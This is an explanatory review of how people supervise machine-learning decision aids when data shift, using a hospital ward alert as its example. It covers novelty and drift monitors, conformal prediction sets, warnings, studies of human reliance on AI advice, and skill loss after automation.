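A supervisor needs to know whether the advice is wrong. Suppose the ward alert names the right cause for 90% of familiar patients and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and that flagged patients in each group are no harder to diagnose than the rest. Over the 10,000 cases in the table, the alert makes 990 errors on familiar patients and 50 on unfamiliar ones. The detector flags 45 of the 50 errors on unfamiliar patients, but about 945 of all 1,040 errors come without a warning. A perfect novelty detector, which would flag every unfamiliar patient and no familiar ones, would still flag only 50 of the errors.

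*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the case resembles the training data. Guérin and colleagues, who proposed this standard, add that comparing how well monitors detect novelty doesn't show which one catches the most errors. They also trained better monitors by removing the training cases that the model had misclassified, because a monitor otherwise learns to treat those cases as safe.

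*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, notes that many novelty detectors can also serve as error monitors if testers judge them by the errors they anticipate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking inside the network and discarding a prediction if the network has not picked up the features it normally relies on for that output. This can happen even when the image looks normal and the output is confident.

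*From Misclassifications to Outliers* describes a system that gives each case a novelty score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold, and accepts a prediction only if both scores pass. With the best pair of thresholds, using both scores is never worse than using one, because either threshold can be set so low that every case passes. But finding the best pair requires labelled test data that include the unfamiliar cases, which a hospital doesn't have in advance. Separate scores could still help a nurse, because a patient with few similar cases in the records calls for a different response from one who is equally likely to have pneumonia or heart failure.

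### Drift over weeks

Some shifts can't be detected from any single case. An 88-year-old on the ward is not unusual, so a single-case detector is unlikely to flag her when the new nursing home opens. A drift monitor compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch. If the ward admits 200 patients a week and 5% were over 85 before the home opened, a typical week would include about 10 of them. Chance would rarely take the number above 20, so a week with 40 is strong evidence of a shift. However, the monitor would miss a single unusual case, such as the one poisoned man among the 200.

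Drift monitors can track inputs, outputs or errors. Inputs and outputs are available immediately, so a sudden rise in missing blood tests or in the number of alerts can prompt an investigation within days. Concept shift may show up only in the errors, which the hospital can't count until it knows the outcomes. Even then, the count can mislead, because nurses prevent some of the outcomes that the alert predicted.

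A single-case detector's warnings can also be used to monitor drift. The detector in the table would raise about 12 warnings a week among 200 patients, most of them false. If the number jumped to 30, something would probably have changed, even if nobody could tell which warnings were correct.

Drift monitors produce false alarms. If a monitor tests 40 variables every week and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff will get two false alarms a week on average. They can require stronger evidence before investigating, but then a gradual shift goes unnoticed for longer. An alarm also doesn't show that the advice has got worse, because the mix of patients can change without making the model less accurate.

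### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A system can also express doubt by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses how many to include so that the right one is among them with a probability fixed in advance. It works with any classifier and doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

Suppose the ward alert's developers want sets that contain the right cause 90% of the time. They take 99 past patients whose cause is known and whose records they did not use in training. For each patient, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the alert gave to the true cause. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new patient, the set includes every cause whose score is at most 0.85, meaning its probability is at least 15%. If the alert gives pneumonia 60%, sepsis 25%, heart failure 8% and the other two causes 7% between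 them, the set is pneumonia and sepsis.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that the order in which the 100 patients arrived carries no information, his true cause's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, and in that case the set contains his true cause. (Ties can only raise the probability.)

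This share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage, and the guarantee applies to its average across patients. If 90% of patients are of a common kind with 95% coverage and the rest are of a rare kind with 45%, overall coverage is still 90%. A nurse who knows only the overall figure may rely too much on the set for a patient of the rare kind.

The argument about ranks no longer holds after a shift. If this month's patients are harder for the model than the 99 in the calibration data, their scores tend to be higher, and fewer than 90% of the sets will contain the right cause. No set can contain the right cause for the man with pesticide poisoning, because his diagnosis isn't on the list. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that developers must calibrate uncertainty for the conditions after deployment. Such calibration is easier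 for a self-driving car, which can observe where a pedestrian went within seconds of predicting it.

### Sets that a person and an AI build together

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which a person proposes a set of answers, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds any the person may have missed. When the person's set contains the right answer, the AI should remove it in no more than a chosen share of cases, ε. When the set lacks the right answer, the AI should fail to add it in no more than another chosen share, δ. The best solution uses one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for the rest, so the AI can be more reluctant to remove the person's suggestions than to add new ones.

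They tested this on stored human labels for 1,200 images with varying amounts of visual noise. At the heaviest noise level, the people's two most frequent labels included the right one for 80% of the images. The combined sets included it for 90%, with an average of 1.49 labels. The AI alone needed an average of 1.65 labels to include the right one about as often.

These results came from stable conditions and used thresholds fixed in advance. For changing conditions, the researchers designed an online version that adjusts a threshold after each case, once the right answer is known. Suppose ε is 5% and the step size is 0.1. Each time the AI drops a right answer that the person proposed, the threshold rises by 0.095, which makes later sets larger. Each time it keeps one, the threshold falls by 0.005. The rises and falls cancel out when the AI drops one in 20 of these right answers, which is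 the 5% target.

The researchers compared the fixed and online versions under two shifts. In the first, the images started at the heaviest noise level and later became clearer, but the researchers had tuned the fixed thresholds on images that were clearer still. In the second, the human sets grew from two labels to three, but the fixed thresholds had been tuned on sets of one. In both cases, the fixed version drifted away from its target coverage and did not recover, while the online version stayed close to the target throughout.

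The online guarantee holds however the data change, but it covers only the long-run average. With the step size above, the paper's formula allows the error rate to be up to 11 percentage points off target after 100 relevant cases and up to 1.1 points off after 1,000. Patients who arrive just after a shift in the data may therefore get poor sets before the method corrects itself. The method also needs prompt, correct answers, but a ward may wait days for a diagnosis or never get one. The human sets in these experiments came from stored labels, a rule-based medical system or simulation, so the results don't show how nurses would respond to having their suggestions removed.

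There is better evidence that people can use ordinary conformal sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which grow when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Large sets can be harder to use, however. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) describes an experiment in which the sets became much larger on images that were hard for the model. The researchers expected small sets to be more useful because they take less mental effort. If a ward alert lists all five causes, the nurse can tell that the system is uncertain but still has to find the diagnosis.

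### What people do with a warning

The most direct evidence on warnings about unfamiliar cases comes from *Warnings and Endorsements*, in which DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an AI's numerical predictions. People should adjust more for outliers, which are cases unlike the training data. Suppose a model's forecasts of hospital stays are one day too short for familiar patients and five days too short for outliers. Someone who adds three days to every forecast will overestimate the stays of familiar patients by two days and underestimate those of outliers by two days.

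Participants in the first experiment made this kind of mistake. Those who had to switch between familiar cases and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one kind.

In the second experiment, some participants got a warning when the values describing a case made it an outlier. This reduced the average distance between their predictions and the best prediction by 35%. Endorsements, which confirmed that a case was like the training data, reduced it by 28%, and using both kinds of message reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also helped when cases fell only slightly outside the training range.

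These effects are large for such a simple message. But the warnings came from a direct check on the values describing each case, so participants did not have to deal with a detector whose warnings are usually false. The task was also one in which the right response to an outlier was a larger adjustment. The nurse has to decide what to do about a patient, and she can't work out which diagnosis to consider from a warning that he is unusual.

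People do not necessarily use confidence scores well, even when the scores are well calibrated. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) gave crowdworkers advice that was about 80% accurate on four tasks, such as identifying the city in a photograph. People changed their initial answers 35% to 56% of the time, depending on the task. Exaggerating the stated confidence could improve their final answers, apparently because they otherwise made too little use of good advice. This would probably do harm out of distribution, where the advice is worse, and the researchers say the method is not ready for practical use.

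### The cost of false alarms

False warnings can lead people to reject good advice. *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments, with 1,313 participants in total, in which people relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were misplaced. Horne and Nevo attribute this to experience, since the labels people normally see are mostly correct. If nurses respond the same way, a new detector could make them doubt sound advice in many of the 495 familiar cases it flags. After months of false warnings, they might instead start ignoring the 90 correct ones, though a study of headlines can't show whether they would.

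Buyers may also underestimate the problem. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, measured how much people would pay for warning signals of different quality. When the event was rare, people did not reduce what they would pay by enough to reflect the added cost of false alarms. Their choices best fitted a rule of thumb in which people treat false alarms and misses as the same kind of error. A hospital that chose its detector this way could give too much weight to the 90% catch rate and too little to the 495 false alarms.

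### Withheld advice and silence

Instead of adding a warning, a system can abstain, withholding its advice on the cases it flags. This keeps a nurse from following bad predictions but also deprives her of good ones. Suppose an unaided nurse names the right cause for 80% of patients of either kind. Among the 585 flagged patients, the alert would be right about 490 times and the nurse 468 times, so abstaining would slightly increase errors. With these accuracies, abstaining reduces errors only if more than a quarter of the warnings are correct, and here 15% are. A nurse who sees both the advice and the warning could do better than either policy if she can tell which advice to reject.

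Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied fact-checking and found that the best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, with the AI's prediction still visible. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing up the cases. People made too little use of the AI mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. The policy depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Out of distribution, some of the worst errors could be among the confident cases, which people would no longer check.

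Abstention also makes the absence of an alert ambiguous. The ward alert normally messages the nurse only when a patient's risk is high, so if it abstains without notifying her, she cannot tell a patient it could not assess from one at low risk. The developers can avoid this by displaying "no prediction available" and the reason, such as an out-of-date blood test.

The absence of a warning carries a similar risk, because a nurse may take it as approval of the advice. A driver can make the same mistake if a car doesn't warn that poor visibility has impaired its cameras. In the ward example, the detector gives no warning in 9,415 cases, and only 10 of these are unfamiliar. The absence of a warning is therefore good evidence that a patient resembles the training records, but the alert is still wrong about 945 of these patients, roughly one in ten.

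In DiSorbo and colleagues' study, endorsements explicitly marked familiar cases. Adding them to warnings improved people's predictions further, even though the absence of a warning already identified those cases in principle. Participants apparently inferred too little from the lack of a warning. An endorsement on a ward would need careful wording, because a busy nurse could easily read "this patient resembles the training data", a claim about the records, as "this prediction is correct".

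## Do people notice when the advice no longer fits?

When the software gives no warning, the supervisor has to notice the problem herself. She may notice an odd case, such as a new mother on a surgical ward, or odd advice, such as a low risk score for a man who is turning grey. Because experimenters can't observe either kind of noticing directly, they count how often people follow correct and incorrect advice, and compare familiar cases with unfamiliar ones. These counts are easy to misread, because people can agree with a model less often on unfamiliar cases without having noticed anything wrong with it.

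### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

Liu and colleagues used two datasets besides the pretrial one. The second, COMPAS, contains records of American defendants, and participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. The model learned from defendants aged 26 and over, so younger ones were the unfamiliar cases. For the third dataset, participants read online biographies and decided whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The model learned from biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

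For each dataset, 1,296 crowdworkers studied a few practice examples and then judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. The researchers divided them equally into six groups. Three groups saw the model's prediction for each case, with the details that had most influenced it highlighted in colour. The other three judged the cases without predictions, although two of them had seen predictions and explanations during practice. The table gives the accuracy of the group that never had help, and of the model on the same cases.

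| Task | Unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar | AI alone, familiar | AI alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Under 25 | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Under 26 | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | Under 281 characters | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the first two tasks, so the AI's advice about young defendants was only slightly better than guessing. But the young defendants were harder for people too. People would be most useful as supervisors if the model became less accurate and they did not. That happened only with the short biographies, where unaided people did better than on the long ones but still worse than the AI.

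### A smaller gap without any noticing

On familiar cases, participants did worse than the AI in every condition of every task. On young defendants, they did not differ significantly from the AI in any condition. On short biographies, they still did worse than the AI, but by less than on long ones. These results fit Liu and colleagues' prediction that the gap would be smaller on unfamiliar cases, but not their hope that people would outperform the AI there.

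A smaller gap proves little, as some simple algebra shows. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and people reject a share c of its correct predictions and a share w of its wrong ones. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so the pair's accuracy is p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w. This is higher than p only if w/c is greater than p/(1 − p). For the older pretrial defendants, p was 68.4%, so people had to reject wrong predictions at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they rejected correct ones. For the younger defendants, p was 55.0%, which lowered the threshold to 1.2 times.

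Now take someone who notices nothing and rejects every fifth prediction at random. With the older defendants she scores 61.0%, which is 7.4 points below the model. With the younger ones she scores 53.0%, only 2 points below it. The gap has narrowed by more than 5 points and her behaviour hasn't changed at all. (In the biography task even a justified rejection may not help, because she still has to pick the right profession from the other four.)

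Liu and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also examined how often participants agreed with the model. In the two defendant tasks, agreement was about 10 percentage points lower for unfamiliar cases than for familiar ones. In the biography task, it was higher for unfamiliar cases, usually by less than 2 points. The next table covers only the three conditions in which participants could see the model's prediction, and gives the number of conditions with a statistically significant result.

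| Result on unfamiliar cases | Pretrial violation | Reoffending | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less agreement with the AI than on familiar cases | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 (more agreement in 1) |
| Less agreement with wrong predictions than on familiar cases | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| More agreement with correct predictions than with wrong ones | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the pretrial results, participants' decisions matched wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young, whether or not they had seen the predictions. Those who hadn't seen them couldn't have been following or rejecting the model, so part of the effect must come from people and the model making different mistakes about young defendants, rather than from people noticing bad advice. Perhaps people have ideas about 20-year-olds that a model trained on older defendants couldn't learn.

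If participants had noticed the advice getting worse, agreement with wrong predictions should have dropped more among those who saw the predictions than among those who didn't. Liu and colleagues report separate tests for each condition but not that comparison. They did find that seeing a wrong prediction made people more likely to give the same wrong answer, even on unfamiliar cases. In cases involving young pretrial defendants, all three groups that saw predictions agreed with the wrong ones significantly more often than the group that had no help.

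Seeing the predictions did not significantly change overall accuracy in either defendant task, so the predictions must have led participants to about as many right answers as wrong ones. In the biography task, where the model was much better than the participants, seeing its predictions generally improved their accuracy on both long and short texts.

Before the main experiment, the researchers asked 15 university students and other volunteers to think aloud as they worked. They rejected predictions when the explanation clashed with their intuition. One didn't accept that a drug offence should count towards a violation because it seemed minor to them. Another asked why the model linked violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. That link was real in the data, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may be more careful because they have more to lose. The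 participants were reacting to advice that seemed strange, which can still be correct.

### Why studies disagree about reliance

Other work suggests that people rely too much on a model when the data shift. Chiang and Yin studied reliance under covariate shift in *You'd Better Stop!* (2021). *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites them and two other teams for the claim that people sometimes blindly accept a model's recommendations even when it makes sizable mistakes. This seems to conflict with the pretrial results, in which people agreed with the model less often on unfamiliar cases.

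The studies differ in what participants knew. Liu and colleagues note that Chiang and Yin studied people who were aware of the shift. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, participants could see that a defendant was 22, but the interface did not mark such cases as unlike the model's training data. Knowing about a shift can make people trust the model less, but it can also make them trust themselves less. A nurse who hears that a patient has a rare tropical disease may reason that the alert system wasn't trained on such cases, or that she has never seen one either and the computer is probably more reliable than she is.

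Liu and colleagues' own results show both patterns. Participants agreed with the model less on young defendants and slightly more on short biographies. The researchers suggest that people turned to the AI because the short texts left them unsure of the answer. That may be part of the reason, but unaided participants were more accurate on the short biographies than on the long ones. If people were less confident about the short ones, their confidence did not match their accuracy. A simpler explanation for some of the extra agreement is that people who are right more often on their own will also match a correct model more often, whether or not they look at its advice.

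The extra agreement was mostly with correct predictions. Agreement with wrong ones did not differ significantly between long and short texts in any condition where participants saw the predictions. Relying more on the AI in unfamiliar cases is therefore not always overreliance. On the short biographies, the AI was still about 8 points more accurate than an unaided person, so someone who followed it more often was usually being sensible. If an experiment reports only how often people followed the advice, readers can't tell sensible reliance from blind trust.

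People also recognise a shift more easily in some kinds of data than in others. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes a study in which participants saw the outputs of medical models with and without a score for how far the input had shifted from the training data. Using the scores, participants learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They did best with images and worst with recordings of movement, and the researchers suspect this is because images are more intuitive. If so, a doctor may see at once that an X-ray comes from a child, while a nurse looking at a column of pulse readings has little chance of spotting that a new sensor rounds them differently.

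People's ability to judge the case themselves probably matters as much. Someone who knows the answer can reject a wrong prediction without knowing anything about the training data. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with quiz questions in which novices trusted the AI more than experts did when it showed them visual explanations. In their own study, participants distinguished correct from wrong advice much better in the biography task, which matches everyday knowledge, than in the defendant tasks. For biographies, they agreed with correct predictions close to 20 points more often than with wrong ones, and the gap reached 30 to 40 points for short biographies in some conditions.

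These explanations fit the results, but no experiment here varied awareness of the shift and skill at the task separately. A test could do so with four groups: people trained in the task and told which cases are unfamiliar, people only trained, people only told, and people neither trained nor told.

Crowdworkers may also behave differently from professionals. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, warns that complex tasks given to crowdworkers may not measure appropriate reliance accurately. Liu and colleagues concede that crowdworkers lack a judge's experience, but point out that predicting reoffending is hard for judges too.

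### Trusting a model because it agrees

A supervisor often has to decide how far to trust a model before she knows how accurate it is. The outcome may take years to arrive, or her own decision may prevent anyone from observing it. A college that rejects an applicant, for example, never learns how he would have done there.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people with limited feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. They gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. The data came from real events, so the researchers knew what each person had decided, but in the first experiment they never told participants which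 answers were correct.

The first phase of the experiment used 20 cases about which people in a pilot study had felt confident. The majority in the pilot had been right about 14 of them and wrong about the other 6. The researchers wrote the predictions of three artificial models so that each was right on 14 of the 20 cases, but one matched the majority's answer in 40% of cases, one in 70% and one in 100%. In the second phase, all participants saw identical predictions on 10 new cases about which people had felt unsure, so any difference in reliance between the groups in this phase came from their experience in the first.

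Participants relied more on a model that had agreed with them more. When their first answer in the second phase differed from the model's, those who had seen the most agreeable model were more likely to switch to its answer than those who had seen the least agreeable one. The difference was about half a standard deviation. Participants also considered the agreeable model more accurate, competent, reliable and understandable, although all three models were equally accurate. The pattern was similar whether the model's predictions in the second phase were right or wrong.

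The least agreeable model could have helped most. It was right on all 6 cases that the majority got wrong, and its 6 errors were on cases that the majority got right. A person who always knew whether to believe the model or the majority could have answered all 20 cases correctly. The most agreeable model, which participants trusted most, made exactly the same errors as the majority, so even always choosing correctly between them would have given only 14 correct answers.

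This experiment had no distribution shift, since every model was right 70% of the time in both phases, but the result shows when people might miss one. The newly qualified nurse on the ward may see the alert match her own judgment about pneumonia for a month and conclude that it is good. When she then meets her first patient in a sickle cell crisis, she trusts it on a disease she can't judge herself. That trust happens to be justified, but she would trust the alert just as much for the man with pesticide poisoning.

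Suppose a nurse judges a model by how often it agrees with her. If a shift causes errors on cases she knows well, the growing disagreement could make her more careful. If the errors occur only where she is unsure, this method fails because she has no firm opinion for the model to contradict. And if a new group of patients misleads her and the model in the same way, their agreement will increase her trust in the model even though it is wrong.

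In a second experiment, with 466 participants, Lu and Yin told people before the second phase that the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases was either 50% or 80%. Reliance then depended on that figure, and earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. On the whole this is an improvement, because accuracy is better evidence than agreement. However, Lu and Yin point out that people might then ignore useful information in their agreements and disagreements with the model. The participants' figure described cases they had just seen, but a hospital's figure may be two years old and come from other wards. If nurses give it the same weight, they could disregard their own disagreements with the model, which are the one sign of trouble they can observe themselves.

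The third experiment varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confidently disagreeing with the model reduced people's reliance on it if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were sure about, but had no effect if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about. When a nurse is sure an alert is wrong, the effect on her trust may therefore depend on how sure she was in earlier cases where she and the alert agreed.

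*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people who understood a system's accuracy better did not necessarily rely on it more appropriately. People can't tell from an overall figure such as 80% which fifth of the predictions is wrong.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University each reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases. They saw a display of each patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated how concerned they were about the patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for those who didn't.

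Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care, with annotations marking the relevant data, and with both. The algorithm did well on some of the cases and was badly wrong on others.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) rounds these figures to an improvement of 50% to 60% and a decline of over 100%. The decline can exceed 100% because the figures describe changes in performance on the concern ratings, not the percentage of patients assessed correctly.

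Some of the worst results came from patients on whom the algorithm performed poorly but whom participants without AI assessed correctly with little trouble. Human supervision depends on people being right where the algorithm is wrong. But when participants saw the misleading predictions for these patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse, even though they had all the vital signs and laboratory results on the screen and the skill to interpret them.

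In follow-up analyses, Morey and colleagues found that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong, and that its presence seemed to change how they thought about the patient. They don't attribute participants' performance to laziness or to a conscious decision to leave the work to the AI. They say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. The experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so it can't show much about experienced staff on its own.

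Misleading advice on historical cases is not the same as distribution shift, because some of the misleading predictions may have been errors on patients who closely resembled the training data. The experiment shows how bad advice affects the people who receive it, but not how often a shift would produce such advice.

A rough calculation shows how a shift in conditions could turn the AI's overall benefit into harm. It uses the midpoints of the ranges, 60% better and 108% worse, and assumes that every prediction is either very good or very misleading and that the percentages can simply be averaged. If one prediction in 10 is misleading, nurses do about 43% better on average with the AI. If a shift raises the share to half, they do about 24% worse, even though they respond to each prediction in the same way as before. An evaluation in normal conditions would have shown only the 43% improvement.

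On a real shift, nurses might have clues that the experiment did not provide. Errors may come one after another, as with the spurious sepsis warnings in Michigan, and ten separate historical patients gave participants little chance to see such a pattern. Nurses on a ward can also look at the patient, speak to the family and compare notes with colleagues, while the participants had only a screen. But they had no one else needing their attention. Morey and colleagues describe an imagined night nurse in an understaffed unit who sees a patient labelled "low risk" and moves on to others while that patient's heart rate rises slowly for hours.

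### Explanations and annotations

Many designers hope that explanations will reveal bad advice. If the ward alert showed that its advice didn't account for a patient's recent childbirth, the nurse would have a reason to disregard it. Liu and colleagues tested an ambitious version of this idea, an interactive interface that let participants change a defendant's age, record or offence with sliders and buttons and see how the prediction changed. In the biography task, participants could delete any word to see its effect.

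Participants with live interactive explanations did no better than those with ordinary highlighting, on either familiar or unfamiliar cases, and they followed wrong predictions no less often. In the pretrial task, they agreed with wrong predictions at the highest rate of any group, though the difference from the group with ordinary highlighting was not significant. In both defendant tasks, they were more likely to say the assistance was useful. Users' opinions of a tool are therefore weak evidence that it helps them supervise. Morey and colleagues mention a similar mismatch in a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

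The sliders may have drawn participants' attention to the wrong details. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants in the defendant tasks to name the three details that had most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, those who had used interactive explanations mentioned age and type of offence more often, and previous convictions less often, than those who hadn't. In the reoffending task, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues take this as a preliminary sign that interactive explanations can reinforce existing biases. Some pilot participants also didn't know what to do with the controls. One reported understanding how they worked but wanted examples of how to use them.

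The sliders showed how the model's prediction would change if a defendant were 40 instead of 22, but not that the model had no one aged 22 in its training data. An explanation of how a model reached its answer can look plausible even where the model has no data, just as the logistic formula gives a confident probability for an impossible pulse. Liu and colleagues suggest that future interfaces tell people how similar a case is to the training set.

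The annotations in the nursing study were different because they marked patient data that a nurse could check for herself. Adding them to the predictions made no significant difference, and they did not protect participants even when the marked data failed to support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction also helped in some cases and hurt in others, but less than predictions did.

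The design of the bar may be partly responsible. A small grey number might have influenced nurses less than a red bar, and they might have relied more on their own judgement if the interface had asked for their rating first. But Lu and Yin's participants gave their own answer first and still changed it more readily for a model that had agreed with them earlier, including when the model was wrong.

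Explanations can also increase trust regardless of their quality. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which even random explanations made people trust a model's predictions more. This is a particular concern with language models, which can write several fluent paragraphs in support of a wrong answer. The AI systems in these experiments gave a label or a percentage, sometimes with highlighted details, so the experiments can't show whether longer explanations would help supervisors find mistakes or make them more likely to believe a wrong answer.

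The Ohio State researchers have proposed a preliminary list of design principles for such tools. The first is that a machine should convey how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has no internal sign of the problem. It could do this by showing the time and source of every reading next to the prediction, so the nurse can see that the oxygen level is three hours old even if the software treats it as current. But their own results suggest that displaying the evidence isn't enough, since participants had the vital signs in front of them and still followed the bar.

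## What happens when a supervisor must take over in an unfamiliar situation?

The participants in Morey and colleagues' experiment had advice on the screen the whole time. But sometimes the advice stops, or the supervisor stops believing it, and she has to do the work herself. Researchers call this a return to manual control. Suppose the hospital's network fails at 3 a.m. and the ward alert stops updating. The nurse on duty has 28 patients, and for two years she has used the alert to decide which of them to see first.

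When a hospital ward's monitoring system fails, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do and then do it. Noticing is hard because a failed system may send no alerts, which is also what happens on a quiet night. If she sees a frozen reading, she may blame one loose probe when the whole ward's data is out of date. She then has to decide whether to check every patient, check only the sickest or wait for the network to come back. Even a sensible response can fail if she has misdiagnosed the problem or acts too late. Finally, she may have to work out risk scores on paper, which will be slow if she hasn't done it for years.

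Skill at a later step can't make up for failure at an earlier one. A nurse who is excellent at working out scores on paper won't start doing so if she believes the screen is live.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants, gives the classic account of why takeovers go badly in *Ironies of Automation*. In this account, designers regard the operator as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

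Taking over requires practice, which the automation has removed. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. She can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from misjudging her own adjustment. She is also likely to be taking over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal work does.

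Diagnosis has the same problem. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argues that they come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results. In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. She reports a concern that the plants depended on those old skills, which later operators would never acquire.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to learn this. An operator who takes over suddenly from an automatic system lacks this knowledge, so she must make decisions with very little information until she has had time to check the plant's state.

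Asking operators to monitor more carefully doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Having operators write down readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also compensate for a fault, hiding it until it is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to fail obviously. She also suggests that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

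Bainbridge's argument is supported by scattered studies, and what holds in a chemical plant may not apply on a hospital ward. Decision support leaves much of the manual work with the nurse, who still takes blood pressures and calls doctors every day. She stops practising how to judge which of 28 patients to worry about, because the alert does that for her. If Bainbridge is right, her ability to diagnose should suffer more than her practical skills.

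### Skills that people never learned

In the working paper *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people learn a task less well while a model helps them. 291 online participants repeatedly chose between a risky and a safe investment using tips from four experts. Which experts were reliable depended on a hidden economic situation. One expert, for example, was right 80% of the time in good conditions and 50% in bad ones. Participants saw what the market had done after every choice, so they could gradually learn how to interpret the tips.

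For the first 30 decisions, about half of the participants also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then withdrew the predictions without warning. They had told everyone that there would be a second part and that learning to interpret the tips would benefit them. The table shows the share of decisions in which participants chose the better investment.

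| Group | First 30 decisions | Last 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model, then lost it | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Never had the model | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The people who worked alone improved. After the other group lost the model, they did only slightly better than the people working alone had averaged in the first half. The gap between the groups shrank from about 5 percentage points just after the withdrawal to about 1 point by the last five decisions, so people apparently began to learn once they had to. Performance fell more among those who had trusted the predictions more blindly.

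The model was still worth having in this experiment, because over all 60 decisions, the people who had it for half the time chose better (66.8% against 62.7%). But on a ward, months of good decisions don't make up for a bad night, and the nurse may not get the prompt feedback that let these participants catch up.

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found a sign of the same problem in a harder task. Each of their 126 participants steered a ship on a screen with six other ships, one of which was hunting or shadowing theirs. They had to identify the hostile ship and say which it was doing. The other ships moved whenever the participant did, but about a quarter of those movements were random, so participants had to remember a series of moves to find the pattern. They did eight trials alone, 16 with an aid that highlighted the most suspicious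 ship, and then two more alone.

With the aid, participants' accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, well below the 87% they would have averaged by always following it. In the last two trials, accuracy fell to 50% among those who had also seen the reasons for the aid's choices and to 39% among those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups together did significantly worse than in their first eight trials, despite the practice in between. Patton and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they thought the aid would free people's attention to learn what hostile behaviour looked like. They suspect that the task left no working memory for learning.

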